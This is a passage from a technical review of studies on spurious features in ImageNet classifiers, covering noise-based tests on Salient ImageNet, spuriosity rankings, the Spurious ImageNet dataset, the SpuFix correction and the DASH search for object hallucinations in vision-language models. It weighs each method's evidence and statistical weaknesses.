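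In the explanations they had to write, workers mentioned the highlighted regions (heatmaps) more than 1,200 times and the amplified pictures (feature attacks) only 29 times. The instructions had told them to turn to the feature attacks only when a heatmap was unclear. Most of this sorting therefore didn't use the feature attacks, the view that requires a robust network.

### Adding noise where the unit responds

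For each pair of class and unit, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 training photographs of the class that activated the unit most, about 5% of the class. They used the unit's heatmap, with values from 0 to 1, as a mask. To check the masks, workers compared heatmaps from the top and bottom of each set. For 152 of the 160 spurious units, most workers said both showed the same thing. Many photographs appear in several sets, so the 1,160 sets contain 52,521 different photographs.

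The test adds random noise to a photograph x in proportion to its mask m:

$$x'=x+\sigma\,(z\odot m),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Here z contains an independent random number for every pixel value, ⊙ multiplies z and m position by position, and σ sets the strength of the noise, usually 0.25. At that setting, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the mask is 1 and 0.025 where it is 0.1. Singla and Feizi added noise instead of painting the region black because networks are never trained on images with black patches, so a fall in accuracy might only reflect how unusual the picture is. At σ = 0.25 the noise is visible, but a person can still recognise what is underneath.

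In the test on an ordinary ResNet-50, adding noise to the fingers in pictures of band aids lowered accuracy by 41.5 percentage points, equivalent to 27 of the 65 photographs. Adding noise to the food in pictures of plates lowered it by 32.3 points.

The main example is "drake", the male duck. The network correctly labels 95.5% of the training photographs in this class. Noise on the three core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by 0, 1.5 and 4.6 points. Noise on the two spurious regions, such as the water, lowered it by 41.5 and 46.2 points. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious unit, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

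The word "some" makes the criterion behind the count of 34 loose. A class qualifies if noise on its most damaging spurious region lowers accuracy by 20 points more than noise on its least damaging core region, even if noise on another core region would lower it more than either.

The drops also show that the proxy's ranking matches the ordinary network's behaviour only loosely. Singla and Feizi show eight examples of spurious units that rank first for their class and eight that rank fifth. Adding noise to the first group's regions lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 22 points on average, and adding it to the second group's regions lowered it by about 21. The examples are hand-picked, but they don't suggest that the order within the robust network's top five carries over to the ordinary network.

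Unit 925 of the robust network probably responds to water, judging from the classes it appears in. It is among the top five units for "drake", "hippopotamus", "black swan", "American coot" and "red-breasted merganser", and the workers labeled it spurious for all of them. Adding noise to its region lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.5 points on drakes and 27.7 on hippopotamuses, but by only 4.6 on black swans and 3.1 each on coots and mergansers. The proxy's explanation is the same for all five classes, but that explanation seems to fit the ordinary network for only two.

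### Equal amounts of noise

Core and spurious regions are hard to compare because their masks differ in size. In most published examples, the spurious mask covers more of the picture, so the same σ adds more total noise. For the drake, the Euclidean length of the noise was 29 to 37 on core regions and 47 to 55 on spurious ones.

Singla and Feizi noticed this, and for 15 classes they also raised σ on the core regions until the total noise was about the same. They report similar trends, but individual classes vary a good deal. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points. For the drake, it uses the core region with the largest fall and the spurious region with the smallest.

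| Class | Core region, σ = 0.25 | Core region, total noise matched | Spurious region, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | 1.5 | 3.1 | 46.2 |
| Drake | 4.6 | 16.9 | 41.5 |
| Ostrich | 0.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |

When both regions received the same total noise, noise in the spurious region still lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise in the core region in seven of the 15 classes, and by somewhat more in four others. In the remaining four, noise in the core region lowered accuracy more. Matching the total can also skew the comparison, because the same amount of noise is denser in a smaller region and can hide a small bird completely. The results for the drake and the wok hold in both versions of the test, but the count of 34 classes would probably be lower if every class had matched noise.

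Singla and Feizi also averaged results over classes for four ordinary networks: ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7. At every noise strength, adding noise to core regions lowered accuracy about as much as adding it to spurious regions. They concluded that these networks don't distinguish between the two kinds of region.

That conclusion didn't hold in a better version of the test. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) explains that the two averages in the earlier test came from different photographs, since a photograph has a spurious mask only if it is among the top 65 for a spurious unit. The two kinds of mask could also overlap, and a mask for the background sometimes covered much of the object. In the new version, every photograph has one core mask, enlarged to cover more of the object, and the spurious region is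 everything else.

They tested 42 networks this way, and noise on the object reduced accuracy more than noise elsewhere in every one. The ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 92.2% of the unaltered photographs. Its accuracy fell to 84.5% with noise outside the object and 57.6% with noise on it. Wide ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 were also more sensitive to noise on the object. Ordinary networks therefore favour the object on average, although they can still favour its surroundings for a class like "drake".

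A network that resists noise of any kind would show only a small difference between the two accuracies. To correct for this, the team divided the difference by the largest one possible at the same average accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_C+a_S}{2}$$

Let a_C be a model's accuracy with noise outside the object and a_S its accuracy with noise on the object. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) is a_C minus a_S, divided by the largest difference possible given their average. For the ResNet-50, the difference is 0.269 and the average is 0.710, which allows a difference of at most 0.579, so the RCS is 0.46. Researchers have since also used Salient ImageNet's masks to compare robust with ordinary training.

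### What a fall in accuracy can tell us

When noise on the water lowers the ordinary network's accuracy on drakes, the network's predictions depend on the pixels in that region, even though the choice of region came from a robust network. But predictions can depend on a region in several ways, and using water as a sign of ducks is only one of them.

Noise adds a pattern to the picture as well as hiding part of it. An ordinary network might respond to the noise as a texture and shift towards a class such as "window screen", whatever the noise covers. Some of the results suggest that such effects occur. Noise with σ = 0.4 on a core region of the titi, a small monkey, raised accuracy by 12.3 points, which is hard to explain if noise only removes evidence. Equal noise elsewhere in the picture would serve as a control.

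The "water" mask also has blurred edges that spill onto the duck. Noise destroys fragile patterns as well as visible ones. If the ordinary network uses a faint background texture that the robust network never learned, noise on the background removes this texture too, and the drop looks like evidence for the proxy's explanation.

A small drop in accuracy does not prove that the network ignores a region. Water is still recognisable under the noise, so a network that uses it may still detect it. The network may also use both the water and the bird, and get the right answer from either one alone.

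Finally, every photograph in the test contains the object. A drop in accuracy on drakes shows that disturbing the water can make a correct answer wrong, but it doesn't show whether the network would answer "drake" for water without a duck. Neuhaus and colleagues later raised this objection in *Spurious ImageNet*.

### Ranking real photographs instead

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, the next step in this line of work, Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022) compare accuracy on unaltered photographs with and without the spurious feature, instead of adding noise. They object that noisy pictures are unlike anything a network receives in use, and that the results change with the strength of the noise. They also point out that some newer networks train on noisy pictures, so a small drop in accuracy may result from that training even if the network relies on the region.

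This required annotations for all of ImageNet. Workers judged another 3,840 pairs for the 768 remaining classes, bringing the total to 5,000. Of these, 630 were spurious, in 357 classes. Whether a unit is spurious depends on the class, so a unit that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

The vote on some labels was close. Three workers thought one unit for the Alpine ibex, a mountain goat, focused on the mountain behind the animal, and two thought it focused on the animal, so it counted as spurious. The workers also checked whether each unit's heatmaps showed the same thing across the 260 photographs of the class that activated it most. According to Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 96.5% of the core units and 86.8% of the spurious units passed. The rankings depend on the spurious units, which are the less reliable kind.

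The *spuriosity* of a photograph x for a class c averages the activations of the spurious units for that class, S(c), after putting them on a common scale:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of unit i's activation over the class. If a class has two spurious units, a photograph that is two standard deviations above the mean on one unit and one standard deviation below it on the other has a spuriosity of 0.5. Photographs of otters in water rank higher in their class than photographs of otters on land.

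For each of the 357 classes, Moayeri and colleagues took the ten photographs with the highest spuriosity and the ten with the lowest from the 50 in the validation set. The *spurious gap* is a network's accuracy on the high-spuriosity photographs minus its accuracy on the low-spuriosity ones. As in Barlow, the robust network only sorts the photographs, and the gap is calculated entirely from the accuracy of the network under test.

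### The gaps in 89 networks

Moayeri and colleagues measured the gap in 89 networks, including ordinary and robust ResNets, vision transformers, networks that learned without labels, and several versions of CLIP. All 89 were less accurate on the low-spuriosity photographs, by 10 to 30 points when averaged over the classes.

They then compared the pattern of gaps over the 357 classes. If two networks have large gaps in the same classes, the correlation between their gaps is close to 1. The average over all pairs of networks was 0.69. Squaring this gives 0.48, so one network's gaps account for about half of the variation in another's. The gaps of the robust ResNet-50 that had supplied the units also correlated strongly with those of the five varied networks they plotted it against. The variance of the gaps across classes was 3.1 times their variance across networks.

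They conclude from this that a network's biases depend far more on its training data than on how it was trained. If so, a single robust network could stand in for any network trained on the same photographs. This is the best general argument for proxies in this literature.

In 15.7% of the classes the gap was negative, meaning that networks did worse on the photographs with high spuriosity. The worst case Moayeri and colleagues describe is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower. The spurious unit for this class responds to the body of a car, and the photographs that activate it most tend to show a whole car, so networks answer with a type of car. Moayeri and colleagues call this a collision between spurious features, and found that 63.8% of the spurious units are core for some other class.

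According to the robust proxy's scores, a car body is evidence for "car wheel", but ordinary networks would do better on those photographs if they relied on it in this way. These networks seem to treat the car body mainly as evidence for a car. "Car" is a reasonable answer to a photograph of a car, so much of the gap may come from the labels.

### Reliance or harder photographs

Like the error rates in Barlow's trees, the gap could arise even if networks did not use the feature. An otter on land, for example, might be further from the camera, half hidden or in an enclosure.

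In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 11 very different networks, including a vision transformer, CLIP and a robust ResNet-50, on the ImageNet validation set. At least 10 of the 11 networks were right on 46.0% of the photographs, and at least 10 were wrong on another 11.5%. Only the other 42.5% could reveal much difference between the networks.

They measured agreement with *error consistency*, which compares how often two networks are both right or both wrong (p_o) with how often this would happen by chance (p_e):

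$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Two unrelated networks with 69% accuracy would agree on about 57% of photographs by chance. Meding and colleagues trained variants of ResNet-18 that differed in architecture, optimiser, learning rate or the sample of training data, and found a κ of around 0.7, which at 69% accuracy means agreement on about 87% of photographs.

Networks that misclassify the same photographs can have correlated gaps without any spurious feature. Suppose 20 photographs of a class are split into two groups of ten at random instead of by spuriosity. If one group gets three photographs that every network misclassifies and the other gets none, every network has a gap of about 30 points in that class. Repeating the random split over 357 classes gives gaps that average zero but are strongly correlated between networks.

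This correlation follows from the error consistency, κ. For random groups, the correlation between two networks' gaps equals the correlation between their right and wrong answers on photographs of the same class. Over a whole dataset, the correlation between the answers of two equally accurate networks equals κ. With κ around 0.7, random groups could therefore give a correlation not far below the 0.69 that Moayeri and colleagues found. The true baseline is probably lower, because their 89 networks are more varied than the ResNet-18 variants, and because part of κ comes from some classes being easier than others, which cancels out when we subtract one group's accuracy from another's within the same class. The baseline could be calculated in an afternoon from the answers of the same 89 networks, and without it we can't tell how much of the 0.69 reflects spurious features.

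The threefold difference in variance has a similar problem. Each class's gap is calculated from 20 photographs, while each network's average gap is calculated from 7,140. For a network that gets 75% of photographs right regardless of spuriosity, chance alone gives a single class gap a standard deviation of about 19 points. Averaging over 89 networks removes little of this noise if they make their errors on the same photographs.

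Random difficulty can't explain why the average gap was positive in all 89 networks. The photographs without the spurious feature are harder for networks, but it is unclear why. Meding and colleagues also found that people with no experience of machine learning could distinguish, with 81% accuracy, photographs that networks always get right from those they always get wrong, so much of the difficulty is visible in the picture. But a photograph can be hard for every network because the usual background is missing, so the spurious feature's absence could still be the cause.

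Two further experiments by Moayeri and colleagues bear on the cause of the gap. In one, they retrained only the final layer of five networks on the 100 training photographs with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random photographs per class did not close the gap.

Changing the final layer could not have closed the gap so easily if the low-spuriosity photographs had contained too little information. The networks' representations apparently had enough information to recognise an otter on land, but the original weights used it poorly, as one would expect if they relied on water. However, the retrained networks were also less accurate on high-spuriosity photographs than networks retrained on random ones, and part of the gap closed because of this lower accuracy. Training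 on unusual photographs might also help with unusual photographs of any kind, not only those without water.

In the other experiment, Moayeri and colleagues altered the masked region of the photographs for all 5,000 pairs. They turned it grey, blurred it, or cut it into patches and rotated each one, which mainly removes colour, fine texture and shape, respectively. For spurious units, they first removed any overlap with the core mask. They then measured the change in accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-Small, on the 65 photographs that activated the unit most.

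The changes in the two networks had a correlation of 0.72. This experiment changes the networks' input, so it gives better evidence than the gaps do that different networks depend on the same regions. However, a large region probably matters more than a small one to any network, which would raise the correlation even if the networks used the region for different purposes. Rotating patches often hurt the ResNet but left the transformer unaffected.

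### Training data or training method

Testing whether training data matters more than training method requires networks trained on different data, but nearly all of the 89 networks learned from ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues varied the architecture, the training procedure and the classes used for testing. Results varied widely between classes, but classes differ in their test photographs as well as their training photographs, so this variation doesn't isolate the effect of training data. Meding and colleagues found much the same agreement between networks and attributed it to the dataset's mixture of very easy and very hard photographs.

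CLIP is the main exception, because it learned from a much larger collection of captioned pictures. The CLIP networks used without any training on ImageNet's labels had the weakest correlations with the other models, and they did better on low-spuriosity photographs than their accuracy on high-spuriosity ones would predict. When researchers added a final layer trained on ImageNet to the same CLIP image encoder, most of that advantage disappeared. This supports the claim about data better than the correlation does, since the encoder stayed the same and the network's behaviour moved towards that of ImageNet classifiers. The comparison is imperfect, because the original CLIP networks classify differently, by comparing pictures with text.

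Other evidence suggests that method matters more than the correlation implies. In the 42-network noise test, average relative core sensitivity was 0.41 for convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNets, and 0.23 for transformers, although most of the networks were ImageNet classifiers. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi conjecture that the heavy alteration of training pictures used for many transformers contributes to this difference. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 had almost the same accuracy on unaltered photographs, but their accuracy differed by 9.2 points when the noise fell outside the object.

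The two findings are compatible. Networks trained on ImageNet may tend to have trouble with the same classes yet differ in how strongly they use the background. A proxy can therefore identify the classes worth checking fairly well but still be a poor guide to how much a particular network depends on the background.

The 89-network comparison also can't reveal features that the robust network lacks, because that network sorted the photographs. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the main patterns it misses are adversarial ones, which have no meaning for people and can reasonably be left out. That argument works if the purpose is to find visible cues such as water or fingers, but not for a full account of an ordinary network's behaviour, since the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues showed that such patterns can predict the correct class. For each class, the search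 also covered only five of the robust network's 2,048 units, so it could miss visible cues that the network does encode.

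## Spurious ImageNet: real photographs that contain only the suspect feature

Every photograph in the noise test and the 89-network comparison contained the object that its label named. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested ordinary networks on photographs that show a spurious feature without the object. They call a spurious feature *harmful* if it alone is enough to make a network predict the class. For example, a bird feeder is harmful for "hummingbird" if a network gives that label to a photograph of a feeder with no bird.

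A harmful feature can make a network assign a class to a photograph that doesn't contain the class's object, as when it labels a wall of graffiti "freight car". It can also make a network mislabel photographs that belong to another class. Fireboats and fountains both appear with jets of water, but more of the training photographs with jets show fireboats, so networks label many fountains "fireboat". Test accuracy doesn't measure the graffiti error, because an ImageNet test photograph is supposed to contain one of the 1,000 objects.

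### Splitting a class score into components

Salient ImageNet started from the units of a robust network that add most to a class score on average. Averaging favours features that most photographs of the class share. A feeder is fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and partly visible in another 15%, so a unit that responds to feeders would add little to the average. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked at how the photographs of a class differ from one another.

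They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist perturbations measured in several norms. For class k, they multiply each number in the representation R(x) by the weight that connects it to the class score, which gives a list of 2,048 contributions, ψ_k(x). The class score is the sum of this list plus a constant b_k. They then run principal component analysis on the lists for all training photographs of the class. This finds the directions v₁, v₂ and so on, all at right angles, along which the lists vary most. They call the method class-wise *neural PCA*, and it splits the score exactly:

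$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{2048}\alpha_l(x)+\langle\mathbf 1,\bar\psi_k\rangle+b_k,\qquad \alpha_l(x)=\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle\,\langle\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k,\;v_l\rangle$$

Here ψ̄_k is the average list for the class, and ⟨**1**, v⟩ is the sum of the entries of v. The second factor in α measures how far the photograph lies from the class average along direction l, and the first converts that distance into points of class score.

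Suppose there were only two units, with average contributions of 3 and 1, and a photograph had contributions of 5 and 2. These exceed the averages by 2 and 1, so the photograph's score is 3 points above the class average. If v₁ is (0.6, 0.8), the projection of these differences onto it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Multiplying this by the sum of v₁'s entries, 1.4, gives α₁ = 2.8. The same calculation for the other direction, (0.8, −0.6), gives α₂ = 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The two add up to 3, and nearly all of the increase comes from the first component.

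A component can combine many units, which helps when no single unit represents a feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues also ran neural PCA on the robust network behind Salient ImageNet to compare components with single units in the same network. For "badger", three of that network's top five units had the same five most activating photographs. For "groom", four of the top five units showed much the same thing, yet crowd workers had labelled three of them spurious and one core. The components overlapped much less because they must lie at right angles to each other. However, a background that appears to about the same extent in every photograph of a class hardly varies, so it may not show up in any leading component.

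### Pictures that start from grey

To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a plain grey image and change its pixels over 200 steps to raise α as far as possible. They limit the change to a Euclidean length of 30, about 20 brightness steps per pixel value. Any feeder that appears must come from the robust network because the grey image contains none, whereas a feature attack on a photograph might only exaggerate a feeder that was already there.

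They made this picture for the 128 components with the most variance in each class and kept the ten whose pictures the robust network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. The search raises one component, not the class probability, so high confidence means that this component alone can make the robust network predict the class. If a picture shows a feeder without a bird and the robust network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, that is good evidence that feeders are harmful for the robust network.

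A machine-learning researcher then reviewed the ten components for every class, taking about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. A component counted as spurious if the grey-start picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five most activating training photographs consistently showed that same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly off the object. A second person checked the 337 components that passed and removed any they disagreed with, leaving 322 components in 233 classes (the ICCV conference version gives 230 classes). Salient ImageNet had found about twice as many spurious features under looser rules.

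### Feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs of OpenImages, a public collection outside ImageNet, by the value of a spurious component and looked for high-ranking ones that didn't contain the object. For hummingbirds, these included photographs of feeders and many of red flowers, which the grey-start picture had also suggested. For some feeder photographs that showed a bee, the robust network and three ordinary ones all predicted "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

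This search produced a dataset called *Spurious ImageNet*, which covers 100 classes, with one spurious component and 75 photographs per class. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature and not the object. Salient ImageNet reports no spurious feature for 46 of these classes, including hummingbird, koala and freight car.

These unaltered photographs avoid the noise test's problems with artificial patterns and blurred masks. But a classifier must pick one of its 1,000 labels, and none is correct for a wall of graffiti, so "freight car" may be the least bad answer. The photographs of bees on feeders are stronger evidence because the classifier had a correct label to choose.

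### The spurious score

Counting how often a network gives the wrong label would depend on which other labels compete with it. The *spurious score* instead compares probabilities. For class k, it takes the network's probability p_k for the 75 photographs that show only the feature and for ImageNet's own 50 test photographs of the class, and computes the area under the curve, or AUC:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_k=\Pr\left[\,p_k(x_{\text{object}})>p_k(x_{\text{feature only}})\,\right]$$

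The AUC for a class is the chance that the network gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen photograph of the object than to a randomly chosen photograph of the feature alone. Each class has 50 × 75 = 3,750 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.85 means the network orders about 3,190 of them correctly. A network that ignores the feature should reach 1. The reported score, mAUC, is the mean over the 100 classes.

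| Network | Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 that supplied the components | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| Robust ResNet-50 behind Salient ImageNet | ImageNet | 57.9% | 0.651 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
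| VOLO-D5 (another transformer) | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Captioned web pictures, then ImageNet | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| BEiT-L (another transformer) | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |

None of the ordinary networks trained on ImageNet alone has an AUC close to 1, so the features found in the robust network mislead them too, though far less than they mislead the two robust networks. On some classes the source network is worse than chance. Its AUC for "flagpole" is 0.279, which means it is usually more confident that a photograph shows a flagpole when the photograph shows only a flag than when it shows an actual flagpole.

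Part of the difference arises because the AUC also falls when a network fails to recognise the object, even if it doesn't rely on the spurious feature. Suppose a network can't recognise 40% of the real photographs in a class and gives them the same distribution of probabilities as the photographs with the feature alone, but ranks the other 60% above all the feature-only photographs. Its AUC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The robust networks misclassify over 40% of ImageNet's test photographs, so their scores would be lower than those of ordinary networks even if both relied on feeders equally.

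A model can also have a high AUC and a strong bias. A ConvNeXt-L pre-trained on ImageNet-21k has an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting. Yet it labels more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill", with only slightly less confidence than for real quills. Neuhaus and colleagues describe "puck" as completely broken. All 75 photographs for that class are labelled "puck", because in many of the training pictures the puck is tiny or not visible and the players and the edge of the rink fill the frame.

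The lower half of the table helps show whether training data matters more than training method, which the 89-network comparison left open. ConvNeXt-L has the same design in all three of its rows, but its score rises from 0.803 to 0.910 when it is trained on ImageNet-21k first. ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes, including separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A network trained to label bird feeders separately should be less likely to treat one as part of a hummingbird. Further training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes lowered ViT-B's score slightly, from 0.931 after ImageNet-21k alone to 0.917, but raised the score of Swin-B, another transformer, from 0.808 to 0.877.

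Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set, not the classifier. The ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B rows support this conclusion. But they also imply that a robust proxy trained only on ImageNet is a worse guide to networks trained on more data, as many networks in use are. Training data doesn't explain all the differences between networks, because ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have similar designs and were trained on the same photographs, yet their scores differ by 0.10.

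### How the selection of photographs tilts the scores

A photograph entered Spurious ImageNet only if at least two of four classifiers gave it the suspect label. The four were the robust source network and three ordinary ones: a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. The researchers then went through the photographs that passed in the order ranked by the robust network's component.

A high α is by definition a large addition to the robust network's class score, so the top-ranked photographs are those most likely to fool that network. The ranking also means that a feature used only by ordinary networks can't appear in the dataset. Both effects make ordinary networks look less dependent on spurious features than the robust one.

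The two-of-four rule has the opposite effect. It makes the transfer look stronger than it is, because it raises the ordinary networks' rate more than the robust network's. The rule excludes photographs that fooled no network or only the robust one, so every photograph it keeps fooled at least one of the three ordinary networks. Suppose that the robust network gave the suspect label to 90% of the highest-ranked object-free photographs, and that each ordinary network did so for 40%, independently of the others. The rule would keep 74% of the photographs. Among these, the robust network's rate would be 95%, an increase of 5 points, and each ordinary network's would be 52%, an increase of 12 points.

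The scores show a trace of this effect. Neuhaus and colleagues tested 23 ordinary networks trained on ImageNet alone, and 11 of them belong to the ResNeXt, EfficientNet and original ConvNeXt families used in the selection. Those 11 scored between 0.779 and 0.834. The other 12 scored between 0.845 and 0.882, except for ResNet-101, a close relative of ResNeXt. Networks from one family tend to make the same errors, so selecting photographs by one member's errors would lower the scores of the others. However, most of the other 12 are newer designs, which could also explain their higher scores.

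The robust network behind Salient ImageNet played no part in either step, so it is a useful check on the ranking. It scored 0.651, almost as low as the source network. The source network's low score therefore isn't due only to testing it on pictures selected using its own component, though the ranking could still favour pictures that fool robust networks in general.

Spurious ImageNet still supports a fairly limited claim about reliance. Each photograph shows the feature without the class object, yet ordinary networks that were not used to select the photographs, such as ViT-B and VOLO-D5, often rank it above real photographs of the class. These results don't show how often an ordinary network would label a randomly chosen bird feeder "hummingbird". Measuring that would require photographs of feeders collected without consulting any classifier.

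### SpuFix

Neural PCA splits the class score into a sum, so one can remove the spurious parts without retraining. Neuhaus and colleagues call this *SpuFix*. If S_k is the set of components that people marked as spurious for class k, the corrected score is

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

It removes only contributions that raise the score above the class average. In the two-unit example, marking the first component as spurious would lower the score by 2.8 points.

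An ordinary network has different units, so the robust network's direction v_l means nothing there. Neuhaus and colleagues look for a counterpart. They run the training photographs of class k through both networks and find the direction b_l in the ordinary network's weighted representation, ψ̃_k, that varies most closely with α_l:

$$b_l\;\propto\;\sum_{s\in\text{class }k}\left(\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\right)\alpha_l(x_s)$$

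Each photograph adds its deviation from the ordinary network's class average, weighted by how strongly the robust component responds to it. Photographs with prominent feeders get large positive weights, and photographs without feeders get negative ones. The matched directions may not be at right angles, so the method uses least squares to find how much of each one a new picture contains, then removes the positive contributions as before.

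This comes close to testing a claim about the target's internals, which requires finding something in the target that rises and falls with the proxy's feature. SpuFix goes further by removing the match and measuring how the target's output changes.

| Network, trained on ImageNet alone | Score before | Score after | Gain | Share of the distance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 that supplied the components | 0.630 | 0.763 | 0.133 | 36% |
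| Robust ResNet-50 behind Salient ImageNet | 0.651 | 0.764 | 0.113 | 32% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.047 | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 0.016 | 8% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.009 | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.851 | 0.860 | 0.009 | 6% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 0.025 | 21% |

The correction barely lowered accuracy on ImageNet, which fell by 0.6 points for the source network and by at most 0.1 for most others. Neuhaus and colleagues count some of the source network's new errors as an improvement, because in classes like "balance beam" the object is often missing from the cropped test picture and the network had been right only by relying on the spurious feature.

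Some of the source network's gain is to be expected, because SpuFix removes the same quantity that was used to rank the photographs. To check this, the researchers collected ten photographs each of feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags, chosen without any network. The source network gave the suspect label to fewer of them after the correction, with the count falling from six to three for feeders, from eight to four for buildings (labelled "gondola") and from seven to none for flags (labelled "flagpole"). The correction therefore works on photographs that no network selected, at least for the robust network and these three classes.

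### What the small gains could mean

In the paper's main comparison, ordinary networks trained on ImageNet alone gained between 0.009 and 0.025 from matched directions. Across all 23 ordinary networks, the gains ranged from 0.004 to 0.047. The second robust network, whose weights differ from those of the source network, gained 0.113, while an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same architecture and training photographs gained 0.009. One reading is that ordinary networks lack close counterparts to the robust network's components, and that robust networks resemble each other internally much more than they resemble ordinary ones.

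The ceiling of 1 explains some of the difference in gains, because a network that starts at 0.85 can gain at most 0.15, while one that starts at 0.63 can gain 0.37. It probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the robust networks still lead when each gain is divided by the distance from the starting score to 1. The last column of the table shows that they closed 32% and 36% of that distance, against 2% to 21% for the 23 ordinary networks. VOLO-D5 also counts against this explanation, because it started with the highest score of the 23 and still closed about a fifth of the distance.

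Dividing by the distance to 1 isn't a perfect correction, though. Some ImageNet test photographs don't visibly contain their object, so even a network that relied only on the object would score below 1. A high-scoring network's remaining errors may also differ in kind from a robust network's, and be concentrated in a few classes such as "flagpole".

The matching step is imprecise. The formula for b_l always returns a direction, even when the ordinary network has nothing that corresponds to feeders. That direction also includes whatever else varies with feeders in the training photographs, all of which contain hummingbirds. If birds at feeders tend to hover in profile, b_l will include some of "hovering in profile", and removing it will lower the score of real hummingbirds too. Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary networks pack more features into overlapping directions, which would make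 this problem worse. A small gain could therefore come from a poor match even when the ordinary network does represent feeders.

Two more measurements would help choose between these readings. The first is how well the matched direction predicts α on photographs that weren't used to find it. The second is how the score changes when one removes directions matched to core components, or to a shuffled α, instead of those matched to spurious components. If removing these control directions raised the score by nearly 0.009, the ordinary networks' improvement would not be evidence of shared internals. So far, SpuFix gives good evidence that two robust networks share directions for spurious features, but only weak evidence that ordinary networks share them too.

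### Vision-language models

Researchers have also looked for this kind of error in *vision-language models*, which combine an image encoder with a language model and answer questions about a picture. These models don't have to choose from a list of labels, so they can answer "no" when asked whether a photograph contains a hummingbird. A false "yes" is called an object hallucination.

The group at Tübingen that built Spurious ImageNet dropped the robust proxy for this work. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, search with the target model itself. They take 380 kinds of object, 100 of them from Spurious ImageNet, and have a language model write 50 descriptions of scenes that might cause a false "yes" for each. In one version they use these descriptions as they are. In the other, an image generator turns each description into a picture, and they adjust the generator's inputs C to minimise

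$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"}\mid q(C))\;-\;\log\left(1-p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object}\mid q(C))\right)$$

Here q(C) is the generated picture. The first term is small when the target classifies the object as present, and the second is small when a separate object detector doesn't find it. The method then uses each generated picture as a query to find real photographs in ReLAION-5B, a web-scale collection. It keeps photographs in which the target classifies the object as present but the detector doesn't find it, and groups similar ones.

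Across three target models, this produced more than 19,000 groups and 950,000 photographs. When people checked 3,800 of them, 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were doubtful. The search also found cues that a person screening components for plausible backgrounds would have been unlikely to propose. PaliGemma, a small model from Google, wrongly reported leopards in photographs of beads, and another model reported dams in images of cartoon frogs.

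DASH selects each set of photographs using only one model, so the share that also fools a second model is a fairly direct measure of transfer, which Spurious ImageNet can't provide. Averaged over the sets found with other models, this share ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2 to 60% for a model built on CLIP's image encoder. Replacing that encoder with SigLIP, while keeping the same language model, lowered it to 43%. The rate also depended on the language model. The more easily fooled models also tended to answer "yes" more often when the object was present, so part of the variation comes from a general tendency to answer "yes". Even so, a failure found in one of these models is often absent from another, and none of them is adversarially robust.

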